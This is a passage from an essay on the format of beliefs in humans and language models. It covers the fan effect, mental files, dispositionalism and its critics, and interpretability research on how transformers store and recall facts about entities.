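A second line of research measured how long people take to retrieve a fact. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes an experiment, which Anderson first published in 1974, in which participants memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the church" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place occurred in one, two or three sentences. The participants practised until they could recall everything perfectly. They were then shown studied sentences and new combinations of the same people and places, and had to say as quickly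 as possible whether they had studied each one.

Participants were slower when the people and places occurred in more sentences. They took 1.169 seconds on average to recognise a studied sentence if its place occurred only in that sentence, and 1.248 seconds if the place occurred in three sentences. For new sentences, the average rose from 1.227 to 1.399 seconds. Psychologists call this the fan effect, after the links that fan out from a concept to the facts that involve it.

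Anderson explains it with a network in which every fact has its own node, and links connect that node to the concepts in the fact. Reading "lawyer" activates the lawyer node, which passes activation to the facts about lawyers. Because it has only a limited amount to pass on, each fact gets less when there are more of them. In ACT-R, the computer model of human thought that grew out of this work, the activation *A*ᵢ of a fact *i* is

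*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ (*S* − ln fanⱼ)

*B*ᵢ depends on how useful the fact has been in the past, *W*ⱼ is the activation available from each concept *j* in the question, *S* is a constant, and fanⱼ is the number of facts linked to that concept. Going from one fact about lawyers to three therefore lowers the term in brackets by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Both records and separate sentences could explain the fan effect, in which facts about one thing interfere with the retrieval of others. Lewis and Anderson found this effect even with famous people. Participants who learned fictional facts, such as that Napoleon was from India, were then slower to confirm true ones about the same person. A longer record should take more time to search, but so should a longer list of sentences. Separate sentences would also produce the effect if they compete for activation when someone thinks of Napoleon. Anderson's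 network has features of both formats, with one node for each fact and one shared node for each concept.

The interpretation is harder still because people don't always get slower as they learn more about something. In 1975, participants took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, probably because they had met the fact about Kennedy much more often. Radvansky and Zacks reported in 1991 that people are slower when one object is in several places, but not when one place contains several things. A natural explanation is that people build a single model of each situation. Several things in a park fit into one model, while one thing in three places needs three. If this is right, people do pool facts, but here they do so by place rather than by object.

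### The fan effect in language models

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, were the first to look for the effect in language models. They put Anderson's design into a prompt, with 26 facts pairing occupations with places, and asked whether a given person was present in or absent from a given place. They measured the probability the model gave to "present" and "absent", whereas Anderson had measured response times.

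The test used Mistral and SOLAR, both small open models of the time. For pairs not in the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability the more facts the person appeared in. The number of facts about the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs in the list, Roberts and colleagues found no significant relationship. They also discarded low-probability answers as noise, using thresholds they chose by looking at the data, so the exact correlations deserve some caution.

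They had chosen Mistral and SOLAR after testing six models on lists of things such as birds. These two were less confident that a bird was missing from the list when the bird was typical than when it was unusual. The other four, including GPT-2 and Llama-3, showed no significant pattern.

In a newer test, GPT-4.1 went wrong mainly by accepting facts it had not been shown. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, invented names for objects and locations so that the model could not draw on its training, and varied the number of facts per name from one to twenty. Over 9,800 questions, the model almost always recognised the pairs it had been shown, with a hit rate of 0.970 at one fact per name and 0.988 at twenty. The rate at which it wrongly accepted new pairs rose from 0.169 to 0.525. The last figure is hard to interpret, because twenty objects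 and twenty locations form only 400 pairs, and the model was supposed to have studied 400 at that level, which would leave no new pairs to test. But the rise began at three facts per name, where this problem does not arise.

Neither format predicts these errors by itself, because the new pair would appear in neither a list of the studied sentences nor a record of each object's locations. Cao and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the familiarity of the pair's parts, which suggests that the model was good at recognizing names it had seen but worse at recognizing which ones had appeared together.

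Both studies put the facts in the prompt, so they concern active beliefs. Anderson's participants had memorised their facts, so a closer equivalent would be to train a model on the 26 facts and then question it without the list. This would test the beliefs stored in its weights.

### Files in AI systems

Philosophers have also applied mental files directly to AI. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that rates people's creditworthiness, and ask what makes its verdict on a customer called Lucie about her. The network receives a large body of information, C, in which her name plays almost no role. Its output might therefore mean only "Something satisfying C is high risk". If so, a single wrong detail in C could make the output true of nobody, or of someone else.

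They suggest treating C as a file. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, they take the file to be about whoever is the main source of the information in it. If most of what matters in C comes from Lucie, the verdict is about her even if some of the details are wrong. The main source can also change. In a story by Evans, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. What they say about "Turnip" is at first about the man who left, but it gradually comes to be about the newcomer as they learn more from watching him.

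The same account would apply to a language model trained on a lot of text about one person and very little about another with the same name. If the model stored all this information in one file, the file would be about the better-known person, and true statements about the other would count as errors in it.

Cappelen and Dever warn against taking the files literally: "Our heads contain no real files, no labels, and no filing cabinets." Their proposal does not require real files because it is about what a system's outputs refer to. It would work just as well if the information in C were stored as separate sentences, as long as most of it came from Lucie. They also think that what counts as the main source depends partly on the interests of the people who interpret the system. How a network stores Lucie's details does not depend on anyone's interests, and finding out requires experiments on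 the network.

For a language model, the record view can do without the metaphor. It amounts to the claim that the entity alone is enough to retrieve many properties:

Curie → {birthplace: Warsaw; number of Nobel Prizes: two; husband: Pierre Curie}

Subject enrichment gives some support to the record view. In this process, early and middle layers add an entity's attributes to the vector at its name, where several can be present at once as a sum. The rest of the question would then only select one of them. Such a vector would be a record of active beliefs, but the weights that produce it might still hold each fact separately, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. To show that the stored beliefs also form a record, researchers would have to find something in the weights that all the facts about an entity depend on, and show that changing it affects those facts together while leaving facts about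 other entities intact.

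## The case that neither format fits

On both the sentence view and the entity-record view, a believer has a stored item for each belief, or for each thing the beliefs are about, and uses that item whenever the belief matters. Schwitzgebel (2023) rejects this in *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief*. He defends dispositionalism, the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with it, whatever produces those dispositions.

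Schwitzgebel borrows Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater moves warily, warns other people, imagines accidents, and is surprised when somebody crosses safely. None of these dispositions is essential, and each holds only if other things are equal. For example, a skater who wants a rival to fall in won't warn him. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts tend to accept invitations and enjoy meeting people, and once we know that someone has enough of these tendencies, there is nothing more to find out about whether they are an extravert.

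He argues mainly by imagining cases that separate the dispositions from any inner feature that a philosopher might identify with belief. In one case, an alien called Breana sincerely says that microbes live beneath the ice of Europa and recommends Europa to humans looking for life, but she has no inner representation with that content. He thinks we would and should say that she believes it. In the other case, she has the representation, but it never affects what she says, plans or expects. She will deny that she believes it, and he thinks it would be strange to insist that she does.

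Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions relevant to belief, so his view leaves open whether a language model can have beliefs. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on this fact when answering other questions where it is relevant.

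All this concerns what the word "belief" should mean, which is a separate question from what format beliefs take. Schwitzgebel (2019) keeps the two questions apart in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P*. He is mainly committed to his definition of belief, and he more tentatively bets that most human beliefs do not depend on language-like representations. A similar bet about language models would be a claim about format.

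### The beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel attributes four claims to his opponents. Someone who believes P normally has an inner representation with the content P (Presence). Apart from rare marginal cases, the representation is either there or not there (Discreteness). It causes actions and inferences because of its content (Kinematics). Particular representations have these effects, rather than others with closely related contents (Specificity). Mandelbaum replied beneath the 2019 essay that, apart from some quibbles, this described his position fairly.

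Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, tests these claims with the example of Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, and she also seems to believe that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, and that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place. If such beliefs can differ in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten possible values for each, there are a billion of them. Specificity implies that some exact subset of the billion caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel calls the difficulty of identifying this subset the Problem of Causal Specification. He thinks there doesn't have to be an answer, just as no single sentence states the precise cause of the First World War.

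A defender of entity records could say that Cynthia has one record for the fridge, and that the billion sentences are partial descriptions of that record. Schwitzgebel considers a proposal of this kind, in which a single complex representation resembles a labelled map. He objects that people don't believe everything that follows from such a representation. A map with a triangle on it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe that. He adds that nobody can attend to all of a very complex representation at once, so we again have to ask which part was used.

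He then raises a problem for each of three ways Cynthia might store her beliefs. She also believes that there is ketchup in the fridge and that the fridge is near a table from Ikea. If she has separate representations for the beer, the ketchup and the table, she still has vast numbers of representations with similar contents. If the representations overlap, the same problem remains and the proposed architecture is more speculative. If they are all aspects of one representation of the whole world, it is active whenever she reasons about anything, so it makes no sense to say that she retrieved one belief and not another.

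The dilemma seems strong against separate sentences but weaker against records, especially in a language model. The limit on attention is a fact about people, whereas every layer of a transformer reads the whole vector at a position. A network can hold several items in one vector as a sum, so overlap is not speculative there. Researchers can also test the causal question directly. If a language model controls a household robot and sends it to the fridge for beer, they could replace the vector at "fridge" with one from a prompt in which the fridge contains a different brand. If the robot still goes, the brand made no difference. Such swaps might never distinguish "there is beer in the fridge" from "there is beer in the usual place", which is awkward for the view that the model stores a particular sentence but not for the view that it stores a record of the fridge.

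Defenders of sentence storage can reply that Cynthia has stored only a few of the billion sentences and can quickly derive the others. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, answers that Presence would then be false of nearly everything she believes, since storing even 1 percent of the sentences would mean storing ten million about beer. He adds that quick derivation is too generous a test of belief. A whole number is divisible by three only if its digits add up to a multiple of three. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by three, but most people don't believe it until they do the sum. Worse, if every claim follows from a contradiction, a person with two conflicting beliefs might count as believing everything.

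Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could find out which sentences a person has stored. This is less of a problem for language models, because researchers can change the models' vectors, as in the test with the number of planets.

### Replies from defenders of inner representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't explain behaviour by themselves. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, a disposition to fetch beer leads to action only when some mental event sets it off, and they think the best account of that event will mention representations. They cite an old experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those who picked out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those who picked out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. If people represent the task in a form that includes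 "not", the extra step explains the delay. A dispositionalist can report that one group is disposed to sort more slowly, but this doesn't explain why.

Schwitzgebel doesn't object to research on such mechanisms. He argues that a general account of belief should also cover aliens and AI systems, so it shouldn't depend on the details of human architecture. This is a reasonable defence of his definition, but it leaves the explanation of the card experiment to whoever can describe the mechanism.

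Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply to a different argument of Schwitzgebel's, about people who seem to half-believe something. One person has known a man called Konstantin since university but gradually forgets his name over forty years, until only a strong hint, such as a multiple-choice question, brings it back. Another, Ben, reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed, but drives towards it the next morning. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear yes-or-no answer to whether either person has the belief, though there would seem to have to be one if beliefs were inner representations. Moore and Botterill say that the name is still stored but has become hard to access. They say that Ben may have a new belief that the bridge is closed and an old one that it is open, or a new belief and an old habit.

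Moore and Botterill agree with Schwitzgebel that picturing beliefs as sentences in a belief box distorts them, but they conclude that beliefs come in several formats. People recognise a friend's face using far more detail than they could put into words. They know what rosemary smells like, and can tell from a few words that a speaker has a foreign accent. If this is right, showing that not all beliefs are sentences does little to show that beliefs are not representations. It also suggests that a language model need not store everything in one format. It might store some dates as separate items, keep records for famous people, and represent the positions of cities in another way.

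Even committed defenders of inner sentences have not claimed that neural networks must contain them. In his 2019 comments, Mandelbaum wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, seems at odds with a language of thought. This didn't worry him, because he doesn't think deep learning is a model of the human mind. He also noted Quilty-Dunn's caution that deep learning might be compatible with a language of thought, since it is hard to know what such networks end up representing.

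### Beliefs as maps

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson suggested in the 1990s that beliefs might be more like a map than a set of sentences. A map of Poland shows that Warsaw is north of Kraków, but any piece of it that includes both cities also shows how far apart they are and what lies between them. One can cut the map up in many ways, but every piece that represents anything represents many things at once, so no piece corresponds to a single sentence.

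A flat map can record the positions of 100 cities in 200 numbers, which determine all 4,950 distances between them. Moving one city changes its distances to the other 99. The map also avoids some of the trouble over derived beliefs, because nobody has to decide which distances it stores and which it implies.

Elisabeth Camp argues that thinking in maps can be systematic too. Swapping two towns' symbols on a map produces a different map from the same parts, much as swapping the names in "John loves Mary" produces a different sentence. So the fact that thoughts share parts does not show that they are sentences. Ordinary maps are worse at expressing claims such as "Curie was born in Warsaw or in Paris" and "every chemist has a teacher".

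The map view of language models seems plausible for geography but much less so for biography. Curie's birthplace doesn't determine how many prizes she won, so a record with separate entries describes those facts better. Marriages are a harder case for the map view. If a line on a map joined two spouses, the model should be able to follow it from either one, but GPT-4.1 often failed to reverse its own statements about who was married to whom. A map that the model could read only from certain starting points would explain these failures, but it would lose much of what makes the map view attractive.

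### A network trained on sixteen propositions

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some neural networks have no stored item for any single belief. Their example was a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded propositions such as "Dogs have fur" as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. Then they trained a second network on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs".

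The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, and no part of it corresponded to "Fish have eggs". If the networks stored propositions as separate items, the second should have been the same as the first with something added. Each network had only 68 connections between units, and it used these same connections to store all its propositions.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon contrasted this with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. We say that someone has forgotten one fact and remembered the rest, or that a person acted on one belief when another would have led to the same action. This treats beliefs as separate states with their own effects. In the network, they argued, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur contributed to an answer about cats, because the same weights produce every answer. They concluded that if human memory works like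 this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Schwitzgebel would resist that conclusion, because on his view a belief doesn't have to correspond to a separate part of the mind.

Andy Clark developed one reply, which is to look at a network's activations instead of its weights. Patterns of activity in the hidden units may group together by meaning even when individual weights have no clear interpretation. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already pointed out that such patterns are temporary, whereas beliefs last. Looking at a language model's activations might therefore reveal separate active beliefs without revealing separate stored ones.

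Paul Smolensky replied in 1995 that a belief could be a property of all the weights taken together. A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

answer = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A positive answer means "true" and a negative one means "false". Question A has the inputs (1, 1), and question B has the inputs (1, −1).

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Answer to A | Answer to B |
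|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, true | 1, true |
| (0, 1) | 1, true | −1, false |

Both weights change from the first row to the second, but only the answer to B changes. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither is specific to B. The answer to A stays the same because the input patterns for the two questions are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives zero. If the patterns overlapped, the change would also affect the answer to A.

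Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore a poor way to count beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave good evidence that no particular connection stored "Fish have eggs", but they did not show that a network with distributed storage can never gain or lose one proposition without gaining or losing others.

### Attitudes without inner sentences

Chalmers would attribute beliefs to AI systems without first deciding what format they take. In his simplest illustration of thought logging, an entry records that a chess program assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain queen move. The program need not contain a sentence like the one in the log. He allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", which include a mouse's map-like representation of places and even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. Most theories of what an inner state represents, he notes,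 appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both, and neither requires the state to be a sentence.

A complete log of a model's beliefs might be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A model that believes Curie was born in Warsaw would also believe that she was born in Warsaw or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only active beliefs, logging only the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for the ones they want. Each option would produce a list of sentences even if the model stored its beliefs in something like a map.

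*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, casts doubt on whether there is a single correct log. It revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. A log's contents would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The argument is aimed at theories on which an agent's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Chalmers can also appeal to the information that inner states carry, which narrows the choice, though perhaps not to a single set.

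*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a related problem for probes. In research on a network that plays the board game Othello, results differed greatly depending on whether the probe classified pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead detect what most experts believe, since nearly the same sentences would fall under both labels.

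Friedman and Duede worry most about distinguishing belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer can accept during a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. A probe that labels a fixed set of sentences cannot distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede would therefore begin with behaviour, varying the model's training, instructions, tools and conversation history to see which claims it continues to treat as true.

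This is good advice for finding out whether a model believes something, and it fits the idea that a belief must hold across many uses. Behaviour is less informative about the format of beliefs, so studying format requires the internal methods that Friedman and Duede allow.

### Changing one fact at a time

Anyone who holds that neither format fits still has to explain why researchers can sometimes change one fact in a model and leave most others alone. If nothing in the weights corresponds to the location of the Eiffel Tower, it is puzzling that a small edit can make the model place the tower in Rome without changing where it places other landmarks. It is no easier to explain why an edit carries over poorly to related questions, although the model may have more than one way to retrieve the same fact.

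Dispositionalism makes no prediction about such edits, since it is compatible with any mechanism. Schwitzgebel (2016) wrote that he would abandon it if scientists found a single structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. He concedes less in his later argument from the case of Breana, because she would still count as a believer without that structure. An isolated edit therefore wouldn't refute his definition, but it would be evidence against a bet that language models have no separate structures for what they believe.

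The map view predicts that moving the tower to Rome will also change the model's answers about how far it is from the Louvre and which river it stands beside. If those answers stay the same, the model was not using a map to give them.

Distributed storage can explain isolated changes if, as in the two-weight network, patterns share the same weights but barely interfere. However, this explanation brings back much of what the view denies, because a pattern that researchers can add or remove by itself, and that makes a model treat one claim as true, functions much like a stored sentence, wherever it is in the weights. If changing the pattern alters everything the model says about one person, it works more like a record. Evidence for the third view would have to fit neither format. For instance, an edit to Curie's birthplace might change the birthplaces of several other chemists but leave the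 model's answer about her country of birth unchanged.

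## Where a fact is held when a model recalls it

When a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the fact has to get from the weights to the last position in the prompt. Researchers began tracing this route around 2021 in models much smaller than today's. They found that these models usually gather many of a person's properties at the person's name and then select one. This resembles opening a record, but the weights could still hold each property separately.

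### One recall, step by step

"Marie Curie" takes up at least two tokens. The vector at "Marie" can't contain much about Curie, because it doesn't depend on the surname that follows. Attention in the early layers copies information about "Marie" to the last token of the name, so the vector there can represent the whole name. Early and middle layers then add attributes to this vector, a process called subject enrichment. Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation, "was born in", to the last position in the prompt. Attention in later layers then uses the relation to extract "Warsaw" from the vector at the name, and the model outputs it.

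In 2021, Mor Geva and others proposed interpreting MLP layers as key-value memories. In this interpretation, the first half of a layer matches patterns (the keys) and the second half supplies the stored outputs (the values).

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such a memory with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. In the first run, they changed nothing, and the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made the model answer wrongly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

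The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring the output of the MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a vector for the subject and return properties the model has memorised about it.

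In their account, the key is the subject alone. A key-value memory can therefore be a form of entity record, with "Curie" as the key and all her properties as the value. It resembles sentence storage only if the key also includes the relation.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order in which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use the relation and the subject in a prompt to recall a fact. They stopped the prompt's last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation's words cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the subject's words cut it by up to 60 percent. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject, so the last position received information about the relation first.

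They also converted the vector at the name into word probabilities to see what it contained. They took the 50 most probable words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

This measure tends to overstate what a model has on record. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the most probable words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Buddhist", "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model associates these words with him, but the list doesn't show what relation it represents between any of them and him, which an entity record would also need to include.

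The last step did more than copy the answer from the subject's vector. In 68.2 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose most probable word was the model's answer. In the subject's vector at that stage, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. For 30.2 percent of these additions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. In such cases, part of the fact may be stored in the weights that read the subject's vector rather than in those that enriched it.

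The roles of MLP and attention layers in recall also vary between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but finds that Alibaba's Qwen models rely more on attention.

### Reading one property from many names

If enriched vectors work like records with a common layout, it should be possible to read the same property from different people's vectors in the same way. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For each relation *r*, they looked for one matrix *W*ᵣ and one vector *b*ᵣ such that

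*o* ≈ β*W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ

Here *s* is the subject's vector partway through the model, *o* is the final vector from which the model produces its answer, and β is a scaling constant. They estimated *W*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in *s* affected *o*, then tested the formula on other subjects.

For 48 percent of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects. It performed much worse on the vectors for names before enrichment. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the formula backwards to find how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. These changes worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's.

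This is good evidence for records among active beliefs. If each musician's instrument had its own unrelated trigger, we could learn nothing about a ninth musician from the first eight. But the formula failed for some relations that GPT-J recalled well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Moore and Botterill's suggestion that beliefs come in several formats seems to apply to GPT-J, at least in how it recalls them.

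A model's internal state at a name can also encode a property that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the same sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2 percent of the time, but their formula still ranked the true answer first in 54 percent of cases when they applied it to the last mention of the subject.

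### A memory with one entry per fact

These experiments concern activations. Networks small enough to design by hand help show how a model might arrange facts in its weights.

The simplest is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain the method, which dates from the 1970s. For each key *k*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ, one multiplies every number in *v*ᵢ by every number in *k*ᵢ to make a table, and then adds all the tables together to form a matrix *M*. Multiplying *M* by one of the keys gives

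*Mk*ⱼ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term disappears except *v*ⱼ, just as the two questions in the two-weight network didn't interfere with each other.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, apply this to a transformer with one layer. With strictly perpendicular keys, a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can store only *d* pairs. They prove that with random keys, which are nearly perpendicular, it can store a number roughly proportional to *d*², its number of parameters. In their main design, attention picks out the subject and the relation from a string of irrelevant tokens and adds their vectors. The MLP layer then maps each sum to an answer:

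Curie + birthplace → Warsaw

Curie + number of Nobel Prizes → two

The keys for Curie's birthplace and Curie's prizes overlap because both contain the vector for Curie. If the vectors for Curie, birthplace and prizes are perpendicular and equally long, the two keys have a similarity of 1/2, where 1 means identical. The MLP layer can reduce the effect of this overlap by, in effect, raising similarities to a high power. To the tenth power, 1/2 becomes about 1/1,000, so asking for the birthplace barely activates the prizes. The number of parameters needed is proportional to the number of subjects times the number of relations.

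This design closely resembles sentence storage. Each subject-relation pair has its own entry, so one could delete Curie's birthplace without affecting her prizes. The keys also combine subject and relation in a regular way, as inner sentences would need to. But all the entries about Curie depend on the same vector for her name, so damaging that vector would make them fail together. Losing many facts about one person at once is therefore weaker evidence for a record than it may seem.

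Nichani and colleagues describe another design that uses attention alone and looks much more like a record. Its weights map "Curie" to the sum of all the answers about her, and "birthplace" to the sum of all possible birthplaces. When the model adds the two, Warsaw occurs twice and everything else at most once. The method works only if no two relations share a possible answer. If the model also had to recall where people worked, Paris and Warsaw would both occur in Curie's sum and in the sums for both relations, and the model couldn't distinguish her birthplace from her workplace.

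In experiments, small transformers could store roughly as many facts with most of their parameters in attention as with most in the MLP layer. The number of facts a model can recall is therefore a poor guide to whether it stores them mainly in attention or in the MLP layer.

### A vector that contains a person's properties

Nichani and colleagues gave each subject a random vector, which by itself contained no information about the subject. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the network learn these vectors, and found that the facts could then be in the vectors themselves. They consider *N* subjects and *R* relations, with the same *N* possible answers for every relation. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a transformer with one layer can answer every question if its vectors have length

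*d* = 6*R* log *N* + 1

and if the width of its MLP grows in proportion to *R* log *N*.

The proof assigns each answer a code of 6 log *N* numbers, each 1 or −1. A subject's vector is a row of *R* such codes, one for each relation, followed by a zero. A relation's vector is all zeros except in the last place, which holds the relation's number.

In a toy version, the codes are (1, 1) for Warsaw, (1, −1) for Ulm, (−1, 1) for two and (−1, −1) for one. Relation 1 is birthplace, and relation 2 is number of Nobel Prizes.

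| | Birthplace | Prizes | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| "was born in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| After selection | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | |

Curie's vector is a superposition, because it is the sum of (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for her birthplace and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0) for her prizes. Attention adds the relation's vector to it, and the MLP does the selecting. For each block, the MLP calculates a penalty *p*, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. It then replaces each number *v* in the block with

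[*v* − *p*]₊ − [−*v* − *p*]₊

where [*x*]₊ means *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. In the birthplace block the penalty is 0, and the formula returns *v* unchanged. In the prize block the penalty is 2, and the formula returns 0, because *v* is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. Adding up the blocks leaves (1, 1), the code for Warsaw.

The MLP here contains no facts about Curie or anyone else. Setting her first block to (1, −1) would change her birthplace to Ulm without affecting her prizes.

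For a million subjects and ten relations, *d* is about 1,197, since the proof uses base-2 logarithms and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.93. A code can't contain a fraction of a number, so each code needs 120 places, which brings *d* to 1,201. Natural logarithms would give only about 830, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the codes are different enough to tell apart. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 60 to *d*.

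Ravfogel and colleagues also construct a key-value memory for the same task, with one MLP unit for each subject-relation pair. For a million subjects and ten relations, it needs ten million units, whereas the selector needs a few thousand. But the selector also needs a million vectors of this length, which contain about 1.2 billion numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar. The selector stores the facts in the vectors for the names rather than in the MLP.

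This "geometric" design is close to an entity record. Curie has one item, with a separate entry for each property, and her name alone retrieves it. But every subject has the same *R* slots, so the model can't record an unusual property of one person without making room for it in everyone's vector. The MLP also reads only one slot at a time, so to confirm that Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, the model would have to read her vector twice and combine the results. The record also doesn't work in reverse. Curie's vector could contain Pierre's code under "husband" while his contained nothing about her. The key-value memory has the same limitation.

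### Which design small networks learn

A proof that a design is possible doesn't show that training will produce it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. For comparison, they trained the same networks with the subjects' vectors fixed at random values, which forced the networks to store the facts elsewhere.

With 16 relations, networks that could learn the vectors memorised every fact once the vectors had 128 numbers, while those with fixed vectors needed 512. The theorem's formula gives 1,153, so the trained networks stored facts much more densely than the arrangement in the proof does. The required length grew logarithmically with the number of subjects for learned vectors, and much faster for fixed ones.

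The learned vectors contained the facts. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subjects' vectors to their answers, then tested it on other subjects. The map was almost always right when the vectors were long enough, but did no better than chance with fixed vectors. They then made the smallest change to a subject's vector that should swap one answer for another. The networks generally gave the new answer to that question and kept their old answers to the other questions.

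In the most informative experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated subject vectors that should contain them. With these vectors, the network correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done this. When they repeated the experiment on networks trained with fixed vectors, accuracy was close to chance.

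The subjects' vectors are among the network's weights, so these results concern stored beliefs as well as active ones. All the facts about one subject depend on its vector, and changing that vector doesn't affect facts about other subjects. Networks this simple can therefore learn to store entity records.

The networks' mistakes fit this too. When the vectors had only 48 numbers, the networks answered 59 percent of questions correctly. In 84 percent of the errors, they gave an answer that was right for the same subject but a different relation, which would happen by chance 0.37 percent of the time. With fixed vectors and similar accuracy, 39 percent of the errors were of this kind. A network seems to mix up a subject's properties when they are crowded into a small record.

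Nichani and colleagues saw a different kind of mistake partway through training, when their network used only the relation. Asked for the capital of France, a model at that stage would give the capital of a random country. It might be worth sorting large models' errors the same way. A model that wrongly gives Curie's birthplace as Paris, where she worked, may be confusing two of her properties, or it may just be giving a famous city. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether it makes the same mistake about people with no connection to Paris.

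### Questions that involve a second entity

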